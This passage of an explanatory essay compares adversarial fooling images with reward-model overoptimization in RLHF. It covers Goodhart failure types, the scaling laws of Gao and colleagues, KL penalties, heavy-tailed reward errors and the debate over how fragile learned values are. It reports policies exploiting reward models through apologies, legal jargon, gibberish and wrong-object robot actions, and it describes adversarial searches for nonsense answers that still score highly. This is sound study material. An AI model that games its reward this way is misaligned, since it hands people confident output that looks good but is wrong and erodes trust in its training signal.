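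On this account, a fooling image is close to being a metamer of a photograph, because the network does not detect what the image lacks. But the network's responses to the two may match only near the output, since Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images and photographs of the same class produced dissimilar activations in most of GoogLeNet's layers.

Excessive invariance explains ordinary small-perturbation adversarial examples less directly, because in those the network responds to a change it should ignore. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to keep their labels under small changes were more vulnerable to alterations that changed an image's true class but not the classifier's label.

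### Confidence from fragments of real photographs

Fooling images can also come from real photographs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers give confident labels to a few scattered pixels of a photograph. Their method repeatedly replaces a pixel with the average value for the dataset, each time choosing the pixel whose replacement lowers the confidence least. The last pixels left are enough for the network to keep its label.

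On CIFAR-10, the fragments that networks still classified with at least 99% confidence contained less than 5% of the image on average, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. ResNet18 labelled 95.2% of test images correctly when it saw all their pixels and 94.8% when it saw only 5% of them. Four people labelled 19.2% of such fragments correctly, compared with about 94% of full images. On ImageNet, the fragments were often outside the object. The one for a pizza consisted mostly of the plate's outline and the table.

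These fragments resemble the mostly black images that SPOOF and Kumano and colleagues produced, but their pixels come from photographs. A search can therefore add a few coloured pixels to a blank image or delete most of a photograph, and either way reach a meaningless image that the classifier labels with confidence.

Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments are real patterns in the data, because a new ResNet18 trained only on them labelled 95.0% of the test fragments correctly. That figure may be too high, because an already trained network's predictions determined which pixels to keep, and the positions of those pixels could themselves reveal the label. Training on a random 5% of pixels avoids this problem and still gave 51.3% accuracy, about five times the rate for guessing.

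The fragments transferred poorly between networks trained on full images. Three other networks correctly labelled only 25.8% to 29.2% of ResNet18's fragments. Apparently a photograph contains many small sets of pixels that are each enough to classify it, and each network learns to rely on different ones.

This account directly predicts fooling images, since a network that needs only a fragment of an image can still label it confidently when the rest is meaningless. It predicts small-perturbation adversarial examples less strongly. Relying on few pixels could make a network sensitive to changes in them, but training a network to resist small changes did not stop it from relying on fragments. Carter and colleagues show examples of meaningless fragments that such a network also labelled with at least 99% confidence.

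### Does a remedy for one help with the other?

If the two problems had exactly the same cause, a remedy for one should also work on the other. ACET provides a test. It trains a network to be unsure about noise images that a search has made as convincing as possible, while CEDA trains on noise without the search. Hein and colleagues trained ACET networks without any small-perturbation adversarial examples, then measured the networks' confidence on such examples.

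| Training images | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 98.7% | 85.4% | 0.358 | 0.692 |
| SVHN | 100.0% | 99.5% | 36.9% | 0.004 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% | 0.034 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 86.3% | 0.010 | 0.267 |

The AUROC columns show how well confidence separates real test images from altered ones. ACET improved AUROC on every dataset, but confidence on altered images was below 50% only on SVHN. Hein and colleagues suggest that altered images lie outside the distribution of real ones, though close to it, so lowering confidence on unfamiliar images also lowers it on some altered ones.

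Training on plain noise had almost no such effect, so the search seems to matter more than the noise. The search exposes the network to coordinated changes, which small-perturbation attacks also use. The measurements cover only confidence, so they do not show that the ACET networks labeled altered photographs correctly more often.

Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with Gaussian noise fits this pattern. Training on the noise did not noticeably change the error rate on real digits, but training on adversarial examples lowered it from 0.94% to 0.84%. They did not report how the network trained on noise performed on adversarial digits. In a separate test, adding random changes to the training digits left the error rate on adversarial digits at 86% to 90%, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

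Adversarial training on photographs gives some protection against fooling images. Santurkar and colleagues found that images optimized for robust classifiers look more like objects. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on altered familiar images alone made detection of unfamiliar images more reliable under attack. Adding altered unfamiliar images to the training improved detection much further, so resistance to small changes provided only part of the protection.

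Averaging several networks did little to prevent either small-perturbation adversarial examples or fooling images. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of 12 maxout networks and got an error rate of 91.1%, and Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that fooled three ImageNet networks at once.

### Which part is shared?

The clearest common factor is a steep slope, meaning that the classifier's lead changes quickly when pixels change in a coordinated way. A short search can then overturn a correct label or turn static into a confident "lion". Two possible sources of the slope are unnecessary weights, as in the example with x₂, and faint but useful textures. They would explain why training against such a search, whether it starts from photographs or noise, helps somewhat with both problems.

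Fooling images don't require a steep slope, because they can be any distance from a photograph. Suppose a classifier's lead, the gap between its top two logits, can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance, and it gives a photograph of a lion a lead of 6. No change smaller than 6 units can overturn the label. Yet an image 10 units from a blank one can still have a lead of 10, which with two labels means 99.995% confidence. Adversarial training can make the slope gentler, but a search with no distance limit can still reach high confidence by going further.

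The correct answers also differ, since a network should keep the label "cat" after a small change to a cat image but assign no label to static. A classifier that labelled every possible image "lion" with 99.99% confidence would never change its label after a small perturbation, but every unrecognizable image would fool it. Conversely, a classifier could reject everything that isn't close to a real photograph and still confuse cats with dogs after an invisible change.

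## Are fooling images a model of what happens when any learned score is optimized?

Fooling images are a good model of what happens when an unlimited search optimizes a learned score. They are a weaker model of how developers train language models, because that training starts from sensible outputs and usually limits how far the model can move away from them.

### The score and what it stands for

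A classifier's score for "lion" is a proxy for something harder to measure, which is whether a person would see a lion in the picture. The score mostly matches people's judgments on images like those in the training data, but a search that changes pixels to raise the score finds images where they don't match.

The same can happen with a reward model, a network that scores written answers. People compare pairs of answers, and training minimizes

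−log σ(R(better answer) − R(worse answer))

Here R is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. If one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the reward model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, as with a classifier's logits. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that get high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

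Overoptimization means raising a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. It is a form of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

An error in a learned score doesn't always make optimizing it harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. Fooling images exist because a classifier's error is much larger on some inputs than on others, and the search moves towards those inputs.

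### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of failure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose that photographs vary in how much they look like a lion, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the score adds an independent error with the same spread. Photographs that score 4 then have an average true resemblance of 2, because on average half of the score is error. Photographs that score 8 have an average true resemblance of 4, so selecting on the score still helps. This kind of noise can't explain an image that looks like static but scores higher than any photograph.

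Extremal failure happens when optimization moves into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer of x hundred words has a proxy score of x and a true quality of x − x²/20. If no training answer is longer than 200 words, the proxy looks accurate.

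| Length | Proxy | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 0.95 |
| 200 words | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 words | 10 | 5 |
| 2,000 words | 20 | 0 |
| 3,000 words | 30 | −15 |

Fooling images best fit the extremal type of failure, since they are very unlike the training photographs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

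Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. In a photograph of a starfish, the starfish causes the orange shape on a blue background. A program can get a high starfish score by painting orange on blue, with no starfish involved. Many fooling images therefore show causal as well as extremal failure.

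Adversarial failure involves another agent with different aims, such as a person who holds a printed pattern up to a face-recognition camera. A search program has no aims of its own, so a fooling image made in a laboratory is not an example of adversarial failure.

### How the gap grows with optimization

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how the true quality of answers changes as a policy gets better at raising its reward. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

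They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The amount of optimization is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one:

KL = sum over answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)]

P is the new distribution and Q is the original. If a policy always gives an answer that it used to give once in 1,000 tries, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

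With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a score of 0 is the original policy's average. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question, and returns to 0 at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000.

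Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as size increased. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the formula's peak rises from about 1.36 to 1.79 and moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but overoptimized by about the same amount.

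Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure alone would slow the gold score's rise but not make it fall. The experiment may understate the problem because the gold model and the proxies are the same kind of network. They may share mistakes that people would notice, and the gold model would give high scores to answers that exploit those mistakes.

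Developers can collect new human comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. If the fitted constants stay the same, splitting the optimization into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to ten would therefore add as much as going from ten to 100. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing returns from repeated retraining.

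Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgments. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments did not produce a clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

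### Measurements from 2026

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a language model during training on legal reasoning. The table shows three early points in the 476-step run, with accuracy measured on 84 questions not used in training.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | How "lawyerly" the answers looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.937 |

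A sample of 84 is small, but a larger test at the end of training showed the same decline. Of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only four right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The score for looking lawyerly had risen to 0.98.

Reward models for robots are closer to image classifiers because they score pictures or video. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that researchers have used pretrained image-text and video-text models to reward robots for completing tasks. It also cites evidence that one such model, RoboReward, rewarded robots that had handled the wrong object, and that this affected their training. A robot can exploit this error without producing images that look like static.

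Text reward models can make equally ordinary errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy's internal activations on eight overoptimized answers differed clearly from those on eight normal ones. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the activations can help detect overoptimization. Sixteen answers are too few to show this, and image detectors that looked reliable on unaltered images failed once a search targeted them.

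### Nonsense with a high reward

The closest text equivalent of a fooling image is a nonsensical answer with a high reward. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find such answers. It earned a reward of

R₁ − λR₂

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is greater than 1. The attack also had to keep R₁ above the average score of ordinary answers. The search therefore looks for answers that the attacked model scores high and the other model scores very low, so it can't find answers that fool both.

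An attack succeeded if the target ranked the nonsensical answer above an ordinary one and a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 examples for each method, and two language models judged 128. The last column gives the human judges' results for a policy trained in the usual way against the same reward model, but for three times as long as gave the best performance.

| Reward model | What it scored highly | People as judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary training, people as judges |
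|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Answers that repeat the question | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Llama 405B agreed with people much less often about the answers that fooled Llama-Nemotron 70B. Bukharin and colleagues note that such answers can also fool a language model used as a judge. This judge and the reward model may make similar errors because both belong to the Llama family. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites findings that reward models with shared pretraining make correlated errors. The rule for counting preferences was also stricter for language models than for people, because a model's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

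The last column matters for the comparison with fooling images. Even after far too much ordinary training, policies mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as excessive formatting. The reward models did give high scores to some gibberish, but ordinary training rarely led policies to it, while a search designed to find nonsense found it easily.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples and trained new reward models. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could also train for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse, although their best performance improved only slightly. By contrast, 14 rounds of retraining on evolved images had failed to protect a digit classifier. Bukharin's defense worked against one method of attack, and a different method might find other nonsense answers that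 score highly.

### The argument about faces

AI researchers have used the difference between generated and optimized images to argue about whether AI systems can learn human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could make an AI system's ideal future worthless to people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense. A face without a nose is obviously wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight generated faces without selecting the best ones, and they looked normal. She argues that if AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, the remaining errors may be small enough to be harmless.

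Critics replied that a generator is the wrong comparison because it produces typical faces, while a system pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest. If a program searches for the image that a face classifier scores highest, the result does not look like a face.

Defenders of the analogy answered that generators don't work by maximizing a face score, and that future systems may not work that way either. One defender set a generator's code to its most probable value and got an ordinary face. This shows that the middle of a generator's code space contains a normal face, but not that maximizing probability is safe in general. Glow, a generative model trained on photographs, gave a plain grey square a much higher probability density than it gave typical photographs.

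Small errors in a score are harmless if they are small everywhere. Suppose a learned score U′ is never more than ε away from the true value U. If s* is the best option and s′ is the one with the highest learned score, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

If a learned score is within ε of the true score on every input, a system that picks the input with the highest learned score loses at most 2ε in true score compared with the best input it searched, however many inputs it searches. Fooling images show that low average error on familiar inputs does not provide such a limit.

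The evidence from image classifiers supports the critics on this narrow point, but limited searches against adversarially trained classifiers produced recognizable objects, so a classifier that is harder to fool can usefully guide a search. The evidence also does not refute Grace's claim about how well AI systems learn, since a network may represent faces accurately even if its face score is a bad target for optimization.

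Some defenders suggested that a system could plan the way image generators follow prompts, by combining a model of plausible plans with a score for good ones. Critics objected that this gives up quality to keep plans typical. Training data contains many faces but no solutions to problems that nobody has solved. They also pointed out that people recognize faces almost perfectly but can misjudge a complicated plan, so the training labels may be wrong too.

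### A penalty that works like an image prior

RLHF usually includes a version of the safeguard that those defenders had in mind. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy, original policy)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, unrelated to the β in Gao's formulas. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β)

Taking logarithms gives the original log-probability plus the reward divided by β. Classifier guidance, which steers an image generator with a classifier, has the same form, with a natural-image prior in place of the original policy. Searching over pixels without a prior is like setting β to zero.

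Suppose a language model writes a nonsensical answer once in a million tries, and the reward model scores that answer 10 and every sensible answer 2. The best policy writes the nonsensical answer about 0.3% of the time with β = 1 and about 90% of the time with β = 0.5.

Quantilization is a simpler limit. The system picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 10% of the original policy's answers, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If the original policy produced nonsense once in a million tries, the system would produce it at most once in 100,000. If the system instead picked from the top millionth, it could produce only nonsense.

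These limits restrict how far the search goes, but they don't make the score more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

### When the penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. A policy can then behave almost exactly like the original but occasionally produce an answer that mistakenly gets an enormous reward. If a fraction a of its answers come from a set that originally had probability q, its KL divergence from the original policy is roughly a × ln(a/q).

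Suppose a policy produces answers with a reward above t in a fraction 10/t of cases, which raises its average reward by at least about 10. The table compares a heavy-tailed reward, which originally exceeds t with probability 1/t², with a light-tailed one, which originally exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

| Reward threshold t | Share of extreme answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
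|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the tail is heavy, the policy gets the same gain with almost no penalty by making the extreme answers rarer and more extreme. The other answers hardly change, so true quality stays about the same. Selecting only answers above a rising threshold has the same problem.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

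Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining the scores of two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, though one result for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one reward model scored highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the language model's ordinary answers, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so a KL penalty easily rules out a string like this.

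The results are reassuring about these two reward models, but the proof assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice. They also expect that some future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors.

A classifier's confidence can't be heavy-tailed, because it never exceeds 100%. Fooling images therefore depend on a search that doesn't penalize improbable images, not on the kind of extreme error in this proof. If an image generator produces lions once in 1,000 samples, making it always produce lions requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original generator. For a fooling image that it would generate once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ samples, the divergence is about 2,300 nats. If both get the same confidence, even a weak penalty on this divergence favours real lions.

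Mistakes that resemble ordinary answers require a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. If a language model apologizes in one answer out of 50, a divergence of at most 3.9 nats is enough to make it always apologize. In *Better Call Reward*, the approximate KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, although accuracy had fallen from 50% to 33%. Even if that figure is an average per word, it would add up to only about 2 nats over 300 words. People can see at once that a square of static is not a lion, but they may need legal training to notice that a confident answer full of citations is wrong.
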